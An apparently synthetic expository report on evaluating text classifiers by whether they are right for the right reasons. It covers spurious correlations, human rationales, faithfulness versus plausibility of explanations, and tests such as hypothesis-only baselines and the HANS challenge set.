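# Right Labels and Right Reasons: Judging a Text Classifier by the Evidence It Uses

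## Correct labels and the evidence behind them

A text classifier is a program that assigns each piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, called *labels*. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and researchers often study them on film reviews, where the task is to decide whether the reviewer liked the film. A classifier can give the correct label while basing it on words that no reader would accept as evidence.

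The review "A dull , lifeless film that wastes its cast ?" has ten tokens, the units into which a program splits a text: eight words, a comma and a question mark. The correct label is "negative", and an annotator who has to justify that label marks "dull", "lifeless" and "wastes". Two classifiers, Model A and Model B, both label the review negative. Model A relies on the three marked words. Model B relies mainly on the question mark, because the negative reviews in its training data happened to end in one. A test that counts correct labels scores both models as correct on this review.

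The words or sentences that an annotator marks as evidence for a text's label are called a *human rationale*. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, collected rationales for film reviews by asking people to highlight whatever in a review would persuade someone to see or avoid the film. They wanted rationales because an ordinary training label records the answer but not the reason for it.

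### How a classifier learns from labels

Most text classifiers learn from documents that people have labeled by hand. A training procedure sets the classifier's internal numbers so that its outputs match those labels as well as possible. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through on paper. The training set has three negative reviews ("just plain boring", "entirely predictable and lacks energy", "no surprises and very few laughs") and two positive ones ("very powerful", "the most fun film of the summer").

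The method, naive Bayes, ignores word order and works from counts. It estimates how frequent each word is in negative and in positive reviews, adding one to every count so that a word missing from one label's reviews does not rule out that label by itself. To label a new review, it multiplies together the frequencies of the review's words under each label and that label's share of the training reviews, then chooses the label with the larger product. It ignores words that never occurred in training. For the new review "predictable with no fun", the product for negative is nearly twice the product for positive, so the method labels the review negative.

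In that calculation, "no" and "predictable" have equal weight, because each occurs once among the negative reviews and never among the positive ones, and the method uses only these counts. Most people would call only "predictable" a complaint.

If we add a question mark to the end of each of the three negative reviews and train again, the estimated frequency of the question mark is 4/38 in negative reviews and 1/30 in positive ones, a ratio of about 3.2. This makes it the strongest sign of a negative review in the training set. The ratio for "predictable" is about 1.6.

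This retrained classifier recognises only two of the ten tokens in the running example, "film" and the question mark. Its score for negative is 3/5 × 1/38 × 4/38, or about 0.0017, and its score for positive is 2/5 × 2/30 × 1/30, or about 0.0009, so it correctly labels the review negative. Replacing the question mark with a full stop, which was not in its training data and is therefore ignored, changes the scores to about 0.016 for negative and 0.027 for positive, and the label becomes positive. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the classifier is a small-scale example of Model B.

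Zaidan and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as credit assignment: many features of a text could be responsible for its label, and the learning procedure has to work out which ones are. Punctuation is one possibility, since the classifier in their experiments used 17,744 features that included punctuation marks as well as words.

### Why accuracy cannot separate the two models

To test a classifier, developers usually split the labelled collection at random before training, hold one part back, and then measure *accuracy*, the share of the held-back texts that the classifier labels correctly. This catches a classifier that has only memorised its training texts. It does not catch Model B, because the test checks only the labels, not the evidence behind them, and because a random split leaves the collection's accidental patterns in both parts.

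Suppose that on some website 90 per cent of negative reviews end in a question mark and only 10 per cent of positive ones do. A classifier whose single rule is "question mark means negative" then gets about 90 per cent of both the training and test reviews right. On a second website, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews and question marks equally common in both, it is right half the time.

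The link between question marks and bad reviews is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the training data but does not justify the label. Wang and Culotta (2020) give more natural examples from film reviews in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*. The word "Spielberg" goes with positive reviews because many of the director's films got them. In a simple classifier they trained, the name of the action-film actor Steven Seagal carried more weight than the word "failure". They count a correlation as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. People have to make that judgement, but it seems fairly easy for single words, since their two annotators agreed on about 96 per cent of them. They also note that removing spurious words should not be expected to raise accuracy on a random test sample, because the same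 correlations hold there too.

Image classifiers have the same problem. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve that task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. No test on pictures from the same source can distinguish these rules. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

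The rule a model learns can depend on quirks of training that have little to do with what a person would choose. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built small coloured images that a network could sort equally well by their four corner pixels or by three pixels in the top row. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule across random restarts. It learned the top-row rule only when the researchers penalised it for using the corners.

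Accuracy can even favour a classifier that relies on the wrong evidence. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ordinary training with a method that tries to discard any feature whose link to the label is unstable across different sets of training data. On test texts from the same source, ordinary training won in all nine set-ups, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlation in the test texts, the other method won in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. A developer who chose between the two on same-source accuracy would have picked the classifier that relied on the spurious correlation every time. The reversal is a harsher test than most real changes of data, but the same-source result doesn't depend on it. Discarding a spurious feature lowers accuracy as long as the feature still correlates with the label in the same way.

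Such accidental cues also occur in datasets that researchers haven't altered. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, traced near-perfect scores on a popular fake-news collection largely to publishers' house style.

### Four possible outcomes

Judging a prediction's label and evidence separately gives four possible outcomes. The table below shows an instance of each for the running example.

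| | Relies on the words the annotator marked | Relies on something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Label right ("negative")** | Model A relies on "dull", "lifeless" and "wastes". | Model B relies mainly on the question mark. |
| **Label wrong ("positive")** | A model that ignores word order learned the three words from phrases of praise: "never dull", "far from lifeless", "wastes no time". | The five-review classifier, trained before anyone added question marks, recognises only "film", a word it met in a positive review. |

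Accuracy distinguishes the rows of this table but not the columns, which matters for repairs as well as for scoring. The model that learned from "never dull" relies on the right words but needs a way to handle negation. More reviews of the same kind might well fix the classifier that recognises only "film". Model B's developer sees no sign that anything needs fixing. Whether Model B still counts as reliable depends on which of several rival definitions of reliability one adopts.

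The table simplifies how real models behave. A model can rely on a piece of evidence to varying degrees (Model B depends *mainly* on the question mark), and it may combine good and bad evidence in the same prediction.

People's judgements can also differ in label, in reason, or in both. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how annotators judge whether a statement follows from a text or an image, sorts pairs of judgements by whether the labels match and whether the reasons match, and finds all four combinations. In one pair, the label changed from "neutral" to "contradiction" although both explanations concerned the same question, whether anything established that the scene was in Colorado. The annotator seems to have drawn the boundary between the two labels differently each time. A shared reason therefore does not guarantee a shared label even among people, which makes the lower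 left cell of the table less odd than it looks.

### Reliance, plausibility and faithfulness

A model *relies on* a part of a text if changing that part would change its prediction. Reliance does not follow from a spurious correlation in the data, nor does it imply one. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, looked for suspicious patterns in a large set of sentence pairs that people had labelled according to whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. In one pattern, the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". The odds of the label "contradiction" were about ten times higher when this pattern was present. Yet editing the pattern out while keeping the meaning did not appreciably change the predictions of either language model they had trained on that data, BERT or RoBERTa. Three other patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa.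 A spurious correlation in training data can mislead a model, but someone still has to test whether the model relies on it.

Checking a classifier's evidence is hard because the classifier outputs only a label, usually with a probability. To see the evidence, people use explanations, often a copy of the text with the supposedly important words highlighted. An explanation can be good in two separate senses. *Plausibility* is how well the model's apparent evidence matches what people would accept as evidence. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation describes what the model relied on.

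Suppose a tool highlights "dull", "lifeless" and "wastes" to explain Model B's prediction. This explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Highlighting the question mark would be faithful to Model B, but no reader would find it a convincing reason to call the review negative. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) gives two explanations of why a film review counts as positive, one highlighting sensible words and the other irrelevant ones. Both may be faithful, each to its own model. If so, the implausible explanation is useful because it shows that its model relies on bad evidence.

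In *ERASER*, a collection of datasets with human rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out that agreement between an explanation and a human rationale shows that the explanation is plausible, but not that the model used the words in the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) go further in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They argue that human judgement should play no part in assessing faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

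### Attention weights are something else

In everyday speech, we might say that Model A "attends to" the right words, but for many current models this can mislead, because *attention* is also the name of a component. A transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT and today's large language models, builds up a numerical representation of each token in stages. At each stage, *attention weights* set how much each token draws on the others. A large weight on a token does not necessarily mean that the model relies on it.

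*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined these weights in BERT, which has 144 separate attention units arranged in 12 layers. In the middle layers, more than half of the attention went to a contentless marker that BERT's input format places at the end of each passage. In the deepest layers, many units favoured full stops and commas. The researchers estimated that, from the fifth layer onwards, raising or lowering the attention on the end marker would hardly change BERT's output. They suspect that a unit attends to the marker when it has nothing useful to contribute.

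If Model A were a transformer, it could put a lot of attention on the question mark and still base its prediction on "dull". Dangal and Shakya (2026) report results consistent with this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They changed the attention weights of language models to give more attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, including question marks. Attention on those tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent, but the behaviour of GPT-2 and a small LLaMA model did not change, and a larger LLaMA model may have got slightly worse. However, these models predict the next word rather than classify reviews. The researchers also confirmed the rise in attention only between nearby tokens, while some of the null results concern tokens much further apart.

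## Defining reliability by the evidence a model uses

One definition of reliability decides Model B's case by looking at its evidence. On this definition, a prediction is reliable only if it meets three conditions:

1. The label is correct.
2. The evidence offered for the label is evidence that a human annotator would cite for it.
3. The model relies on that evidence.

A classifier is reliable to the extent that its predictions meet all three. No single author seems to have come up with this definition. Its parts come from several lines of research, most of which call the property something else, such as "right for the right reasons", "credible" or "trustworthy".

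Model A meets all three conditions on the running example. Model B fails one, and which one depends on the explanation that comes with its prediction. A faithful explanation highlights the question mark, which no annotator would cite, while a plausible one highlights words the model does not rely on.

A model that relies on both good and bad evidence falls in between. *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) handles such cases by requiring the model's answer to change when relevant evidence is removed and stay the same when irrelevant evidence is removed. The paper tests a model that reads a table of facts from Wikipedia and decides whether a sentence follows from the table, contradicts it, or does neither. One table describes the album *Breakfast in America*, and one sentence calls it a 46-minute pop album. Deleting the genre or length row should change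 the answer from "follows" to "neither", but deleting the producer row should not change it. Similarly, in the film review, changing the annotator's words should alter the prediction, but swapping the question mark for a full stop should not. Few models would pass this test on every text, which is a reason to treat reliability as a matter of degree.

### What each condition rules out

A review can contain evidence for both labels, so a model can rely on the kind of words that annotators mark and still be wrong. *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020) includes a review whose writer reports that critics found the film "unfunny and dreadfully boring". The writer disagrees and recommends it to anyone who wants "an enjoyable movie and a good time". Suppose a classifier labels this review negative because of the critics' words. An annotator defending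 that label would cite the same words, so the prediction would count as reliable if the definition did not also require a correct label.

Without the requirement of human evidence, any cue would be acceptable if it produced the correct label and the explanation reported it accurately. Pruthi and colleagues give the example "A horror movie that lacks cohesion." The word "horror" predicts a negative review because horror films tend to get lower ratings than other films, but an expert would mark only "lacks cohesion" as the reason this review is negative.

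Sometimes the text contains no evidence for a correct label. In *EviDial*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that read interviews with people who may be depressed and predict which symptoms each person has. In their opening example, a model predicts that a respondent has no sleep problem and the clinical record agrees, but the interview never touched on sleep. A person who denies sleeping badly can have the same label as someone who was never asked, but only the denial is evidence for it. The researchers tested three models with four styles of prompt on 87 such judgements. Depending on the model and prompt, between 69.2 and 96.9 per cent of the correct predictions lacked sufficient support in the dialogue.

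That range partly reflects a strict rule. A dialogue counts as sufficient evidence that a symptom is absent only if it covers every component of the symptom, and no case in the collection met that standard. Every correct prediction of "no symptom" therefore counted as unsupported. But the dialogue also lacked sufficient evidence in 76 per cent of the cases where the clinical record reported the symptom. Xu and colleagues say that their result concerns what the text supports, not how the models arrived at their answers.

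Dropping the requirement of reliance has a less obvious drawback, since the prediction would still come with a correct label and a sensible justification. For example, the system that Pruthi and colleagues built first classifies a review, and then a second component selects evidence for whichever label it receives. For the review that quotes the critics, this component selects the critics' complaint when it receives "negative" and the recommendation when it receives "positive". Either selection helps a reader check the label. But because the system can also justify a label it did not assign, its justification does not by itself show why it assigned the other one. Adding the component also barely changed the classification accuracy, which was 93.1 per cent without it and 93.3 per cent with it.

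*BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of neural networks that work on linked data, objects to calling an explanation "accurate" because it resembles a human rationale, since the resemblance might reflect only the humans' reasoning. Attention weights don't establish which evidence a model uses either. *Attend to Evidence* (2026) describes how to train models that answer questions about images to concentrate their attention on the relevant regions, but concedes that this concentration does not establish that the models rely on those regions. The researchers therefore also masked the regions and compared the effect with that of masking an irrelevant region of the same size and shape.

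### Earlier formulations

Ross and colleagues call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct. They call it right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned generalise well and conform to what experts know about the problem. They use "rules" to mean whatever procedure turns an input into a decision, even if nobody can identify it by inspecting the model. Their definition therefore takes into account what the model relies on, because the rules are what it uses to decide.

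Their definition judges a model's rules as a whole, whereas the three conditions apply to one prediction at a time. Unlike the three conditions, it also requires the model to generalise well. This makes "right for the right reasons" stronger praise, but it also means that nobody can discover by experiment that such models generalise well, because they do so by definition.

Expert knowledge does not always settle which rules are acceptable. Ross and colleagues trained a network to distinguish posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christian one, and it was 94 per cent accurate. Some of the words it used made obvious sense, such as "church" as a sign of the Christian group. Others did not, such as "13" for the Christian group and "edu" for the atheist one. A few were debatable, such as "freedom" for the atheist group and "friends" for the Christian one.

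Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization*, define a credible network as one that can explain its predictions in a way that agrees with well-established knowledge of the subject. The definition does not require correct labels or good generalisation, though they expect credible networks to generalise better and treat this as a benefit to test. Because the definition concerns explanations, an explanation method that always highlighted sensible words would make every network look credible. Du and colleagues guard against this by requiring the method to be faithful, so credibility still depends on the evidence the network relies on.

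Pruthi and colleagues distinguish *explanations* from *evidence*, although the word "explanation" often covers both. An explanation is specific to a model and shows why it made a prediction, and there is no correct answer to compare it with. Evidence is specific to the task and lets a user verify a prediction quickly, and researchers can compare it with what people have marked. In the horror example, "horror" may be the true explanation of a model's prediction while "lacks cohesion" is the evidence for the label. In these terms, the three-condition definition requires the explanation to match the evidence and the label to be correct.

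Two of these groups come close to calling this property reliability, though neither formally defines the word. Du and colleagues mention an image classifier that tells huskies from wolves by checking for snow in the background, and say that relying on such biases makes models "unreliable". Gupta and colleagues describe their table-reading model as "far from being reliable" even though it was about 75 per cent accurate on an ordinary test set, where people scored 84 per cent. They found that it ignored relevant rows, depended heavily on how the sentence was built, and drew on knowledge from its earlier training instead of the table. In a version of the task, a model given only the sentences still got 60 per cent right, which gives some idea of how much such cues can help.

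### Other meanings of reliability

"Reliability" more often has a meaning that doesn't involve human evidence. In *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020) use it to mean how far one can count on a particular prediction to be accurate. They draw on a classical theory in philosophy, which holds that a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. They treat the classifier's output as the belief. They drop the truth requirement, leaving only justified belief, because nobody has the true label when a classifier is in use.

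Justification, for them, comes from similar training examples. Their procedure takes a new input and, at one or more layers of the network, looks up the training examples whose internal representations lie close to it. It then collects the labels of those neighbours:

- If all the neighbours have the label that the network predicted, the output is "I know".
- If the neighbours include that label and others as well, the output is "I may know".
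- If some layer has no neighbours close enough, or none of the neighbours has the predicted label, the output is "I don't know".

Model B could do well on this test. If its internal representations mostly record whether a review ends in a question mark, the neighbours of the running example are other reviews that end in one. Those reviews were negative in the training data, so the procedure outputs "I know". It would give the same output for a positive review that ends in a question mark, even though the model's label would be wrong.

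The philosophical theory also fits the three-condition definition fairly well, with human evidence as the justification. Philosophers distinguish having good grounds for a belief from holding the belief because of those grounds, and the reliance requirement applies the same distinction to models. But the three conditions still require the prediction to be true, so an auditor can apply them only to texts whose correct labels are known, whereas the procedure of Virani and colleagues can flag a doubtful prediction while the classifier is in use.

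"Trustworthy" is also used in two senses. In *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, de Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021) observe that researchers working on explaining models rarely define the word, but tend to assume that a trustworthy model bases its predictions on factors that experts in the field accept. They instead call a prediction trustworthy if it is reasonable given the training data, which they distinguish from whether it is correct. They tested models that predict quantities such as sales. Across 117 combinations of dataset, model and source of error, the correlation between their trust score and the size of the error averaged about −0.56. Higher trust generally went with smaller errors, but in some combinations there was almost no relationship.

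*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses "rationale" and "reliability" in different senses from this report. Its rationales are reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer, not passages that an annotator marks. By reliability it means *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It measures this with expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. The measure groups predictions by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighting larger groups more heavily.

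Calibration has little to do with evidence, as the two websites from the earlier example show. Suppose the rule "question mark means negative" always reports 90 per cent confidence. On the first website it is right 90 per cent of the time, so its calibration error is zero. On the second it is right half the time, so its calibration error is 0.4, even though the evidence is equally bad on both.

Calibration can also improve while accuracy falls. Zhu and colleagues compared training on answers alone with training on answers plus reasoning steps. Adding the reasoning steps lowered accuracy on 11 of 18 tasks and improved calibration on 12, so both changes occurred on at least five tasks.

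In everyday speech, a reliable classifier is one that stays accurate under all the conditions in which people will use it. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that testing alone cannot establish this. Infinitely many models can fit the same data yet make different predictions about the next case, so every estimate of future error rests on assumptions about the model. People can assess those assumptions only if they understand the model to some degree. Scorzato thus makes interpretability a precondition for judging reliability, but does not require the model to use the evidence that a person would.

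### The case for judging models by their evidence

A model that relies on bad evidence can fail suddenly when conditions change. Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a corner of each image in a collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network got 99.6 per cent of the training images right but only 55 per cent of the test images. Without the squares, it had reached 96 per cent on the test images. The case is contrived, but two explanation methods revealed that the network was using the square, so a developer who checked its evidence could have found the problem before the shades changed.

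Using a model can itself change the conditions it works under, as a medical model they describe shows. The model predicted which pneumonia patients would have to return to hospital, so that doctors could decide whom to treat first. It learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but patients with asthma did better in the records because hospitals had given them better care. A test on other records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. But a hospital that acted on it would have withdrawn the care that made those patients do better. A doctor who saw the rule could have objected to it straight away.

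Accountability also matters, especially where rules say what a decision must take into account. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021) reports networks that reached high accuracy on simulated legal decisions while largely ignoring imputability, roughly the question of whether the law can hold a person responsible for an unlawful act. The general test set did not expose this, but the researchers found it with test cases they designed around imputability.

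The reasons behind a decision can sometimes prove that a classifier is biased, even when the decision itself is unbiased. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) shows this with a logic for classifiers that take yes-or-no inputs. Suppose a college's admissions classifier admits anyone who passed the entrance exam, and also any man with work experience. A man who passed the exam and has work experience would also have been admitted as a woman, so the decision to admit him is unbiased. But a full list of the reasons that were each enough to admit him includes being a man with work experience. The classifier would therefore admit some men who haven't passed the exam and reject women who are otherwise identical.

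A person affected by a decision may want to contest it. If a platform removes a post as hate speech and tells its writer that the evidence was a particular slur, the writer can reply that the post was quoting someone else in order to criticise them. This works only if the evidence is something people can argue about, which a question mark is not. The classifier must also have relied on the slur. Otherwise the writer may win the argument about that word while the classifier keeps removing similar posts for another reason.

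### Good evidence without dependable accuracy

The main objection to the definition is that a model can use approved evidence and still often be wrong, or use unapproved evidence and be dependably right. Suppose a classifier that relies only on words an annotator would mark gets 80 per cent of reviews right on both websites, while the question-mark rule gets 90 per cent right on the first and 50 per cent on the second. Someone who classifies reviews only from the first website, and expects it to stay as it is, makes half as many errors with the question-mark rule. If a share *p* of the reviews comes from the second website, the rule's accuracy is 90 − 40*p* per cent, so it is the better choice as long as *p* is below a quarter.

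Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a dependable process, would say that such a record is enough. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, largely agree where prediction is the only aim. But they argue that scientists cannot conclude that nature works as a model does from accurate predictions and a faithful explanation of the model, however good both are, because neither shows how nature produces the outcomes. That gap may not matter to someone who wants only the right output.

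*Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (2022) makes a similar point: if the data fully represent a well-defined task and a model solves it perfectly, understanding the model is arguably secondary. This condition is very hard to meet outside artificial datasets, because websites change their style and new kinds of writer appear. Scorzato adds a more practical exemption for cases where someone checks each output independently, as when a laboratory tests candidate drugs proposed by a program. The check provides the assurance, so the program only needs to save time.

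Real models can also become more accurate without the evidence they use getting closer to the evidence people mark. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) compared models that predict the outcomes of legal cases from the facts alone with models that also consider the relevant articles of law. The second kind scored better on all three measures of classification, but the evidence both kinds used matched the passages marked by legal experts about equally poorly. The paper concludes that the models might be right for the wrong reasons. Another possibility is that the experts' markings are an imperfect standard, since the experts also disagreed among themselves.

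These points don't make the definition wrong, but they limit what one can conclude from it. Using the evidence a person would cite is different from being dependably accurate. The idea that using such evidence tends to make a model dependably accurate is an empirical hypothesis, which may hold for some tasks and models and fail for others.

Some correlations support this definition. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) tested two commercial language models on five datasets and found that they tended to get the label wrong when they failed to pick out the evidence that people had marked. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) examined 2,446 medical reports with expert rationales. Under every training method it tested, the words with the most attention overlapped more with the rationales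 when the prediction was correct. Neither result shows that using human evidence made the predictions correct. A confusing text could cause a model both to choose the wrong label and to miss the evidence, and a model can pick out evidence on request or pay attention to it without relying on it.

Experiments that push models to use the same evidence as people test the hypothesis more directly, and their results are mixed. Du and colleagues found that this raised accuracy considerably on new data, but not always on held-out texts from the same source as the training data. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found that it could help on unfamiliar topics, but not consistently across tasks and models.

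In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared steering models towards human rationales with steering them towards randomly chosen words, which earlier work had not done. The random words often helped about as much, which suggests that some of the benefit credited to human evidence comes from the extra noise in training. Human rationales did better in one situation, where the researchers changed the punctuation of film reviews so that question marks went with negative reviews and exclamation marks with positive ones. When this cue was strong, human rationales did more than random words to stop the models from depending on it. If that result holds more widely, human evidence matters most for classifiers like Model B, whose training data contain an easy shortcut.

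## Tests that change or remove the evidence in a text

A developer who suspects that Model B relies on the question mark can replace it with a full stop and run the model again, without looking inside the model or asking it for an explanation. Researchers have built larger tests on the same principle. The table below applies four of them to the running example. It assumes that in other reviews, too, Model A relies on the words an annotator would mark.

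| Test | What the models receive | Correct label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the evidence | "A , film that its cast ?" | None, since nothing supports either label | Can only guess | Negative |
| Choose a text on which the shortcut is wrong | "Who could fail to love this film ?" | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Edit the text so that its label flips | "A sharp , lively film that rewards its cast ?" | Positive | Positive | Negative |
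| Collect new data | Reviews from a website where question marks are equally common in good and bad reviews | Varies | About as accurate as before | Right about half the time |

Much of the early work used *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding how a first sentence, the *premise*, relates to a second, the *hypothesis*. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. The task suits these tests because it should be impossible to do without reading both sentences.

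### Withholding the evidence

The premises in SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs, are photo captions. Crowd workers read each caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. A classifier given only the hypotheses should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3 per cent of the time. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it got 67.0 per cent right. On MultiNLI, a later collection with premises from several genres, it got 53.9 per cent right, against 35.4 per cent for the most common label.

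The classifier had picked up the workers' writing habits. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock, the entailed hypothesis says that "at least three people" are there. The neutral one adds that she is selling the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradiction says that she is "not taking money" for them. Across the collection, vague numbers and general words such as "animal" were associated with entailment, stated purposes with neutral, and negation with contradiction. "Sleeping" was a sign of contradiction because it conflicts with almost any activity in a photo. So was "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

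Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten NLI datasets. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them and no better on the other four. On one of the six it scored 86.6 per cent, higher than the best published system that read both sentences (80.6 per cent). The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses specifically for the dataset.

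*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also scored well when language models wrote the hypotheses. A classifier trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on another model's than on SNLI, so the models may produce similar wording patterns.

These results show that the data contain cues, but a model that reads both sentences might not use them. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test pairs into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4 per cent on the easy pairs and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. This conclusion is plausible, but the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons. The model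 also scored far above chance on the hard pairs, so it must have used something besides the cues the simple classifier found.

Deleting the easy pairs doesn't clean the data either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if we remove every contradiction containing "no", the remaining hypotheses with "no" are mostly neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a cue for those labels instead.

A dataset can also pass a hypothesis-only test and still contain an easy shortcut. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) lists pairs whose hypotheses all say that a child is crying. The premise mentions a camera in the contradictions but not in the entailments. A model that sees only the hypothesis can't tell the two labels apart, but a model that sees both sentences can learn to predict contradiction from "camera" plus "crying".

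Current language models also do surprisingly well when part of the input is missing. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer choices from multiple-choice exams without the questions, and all of them beat chance. GPT-5 got 55.7 per cent right on a set of school science questions, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four choices.

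This success doesn't always come from a shortcut. The researchers read 180 samples of the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. Some of it was shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but the models often tried to work out the missing question. When they did, their guess matched the real question for 83 per cent of correct answers and 9 per cent of incorrect ones. Balepur and colleagues treat the written reasoning as only soft evidence of how the models reached their answers. Still, working out a missing question takes knowledge of the subject, which is what the exam is supposed to measure.

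*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed exam questions, gives another reason to distinguish between the two. It looks for shortcuts by having three strong models answer exam questions from the choices alone. Models score much higher than usual on questions they can answer this way, but slightly lower than usual on questions the toolkit flags as having a shortcut.

### Texts on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer

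If we can guess which shortcut a model has learned, we can write texts on which the shortcut gives the wrong label. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for three rules that an NLI model might learn instead of the task. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rules give every pair the label "entailment", which is correct for only half of them. For each rule, the table gives a pair on which it fails. It also gives BERT's accuracy on pairs where "entailment" is correct and on pairs where it is not.

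| Rule | Pair on which the rule wrongly says "entailment" | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexical overlap*: a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| *Subsequence*: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
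| *Constituent*: a premise entails any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

BERT was trained on MultiNLI and scored 84 per cent on its ordinary test. The three other models did worse than BERT on most of the pairs that break the rules, and never got more than 11 per cent of any type right. HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", so a model that could not interpret the sentences and guessed should score near 50 per cent. Scores close to zero mean that the models consistently gave the answer that the rules predict.

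The training data favours the rules. In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 pairs fit the lexical overlap rule and 261 break it, so the rule is right about 89 per cent of the time when it applies. People did not seem to follow the rules. Crowd workers labelled 76 per cent of a sample of HANS correctly, and their accuracy was almost the same whether the rules gave the right or wrong answer. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent.

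When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the same templates to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100 per cent. To see whether it had only memorised the templates, they left some of them out of the added data. BERT handled several of the missing templates well, but its accuracy on pairs such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors" fell from 100 per cent before the extra training to zero afterwards. The added data paired passive premises only with hypotheses that did not follow from them, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

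Researchers still use HANS to test ways of discouraging shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT, a model from 2018, to discount the suspicious patterns their method had found. Its accuracy on the pairs that break the lexical overlap rule rose from 9.5 to 54.3 per cent, and its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by less than one percentage point. The improvement is large, but 54.3 per cent is close to chance, and the result varied widely between training runs.

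Word overlap can also be a shortcut in tests for newer models. In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that generates logic puzzles. Each puzzle has some premises and a statement, and the model has to say whether the statement is true, false or uncertain. The program takes true and false statements from the argument but uncertain ones from elsewhere, so the uncertain statements share few words with the premises. A rule based on this overlap and on negating phrases gets 71.8 per cent of the puzzles right without any reasoning, more than GPT-4o (65.6 per cent).

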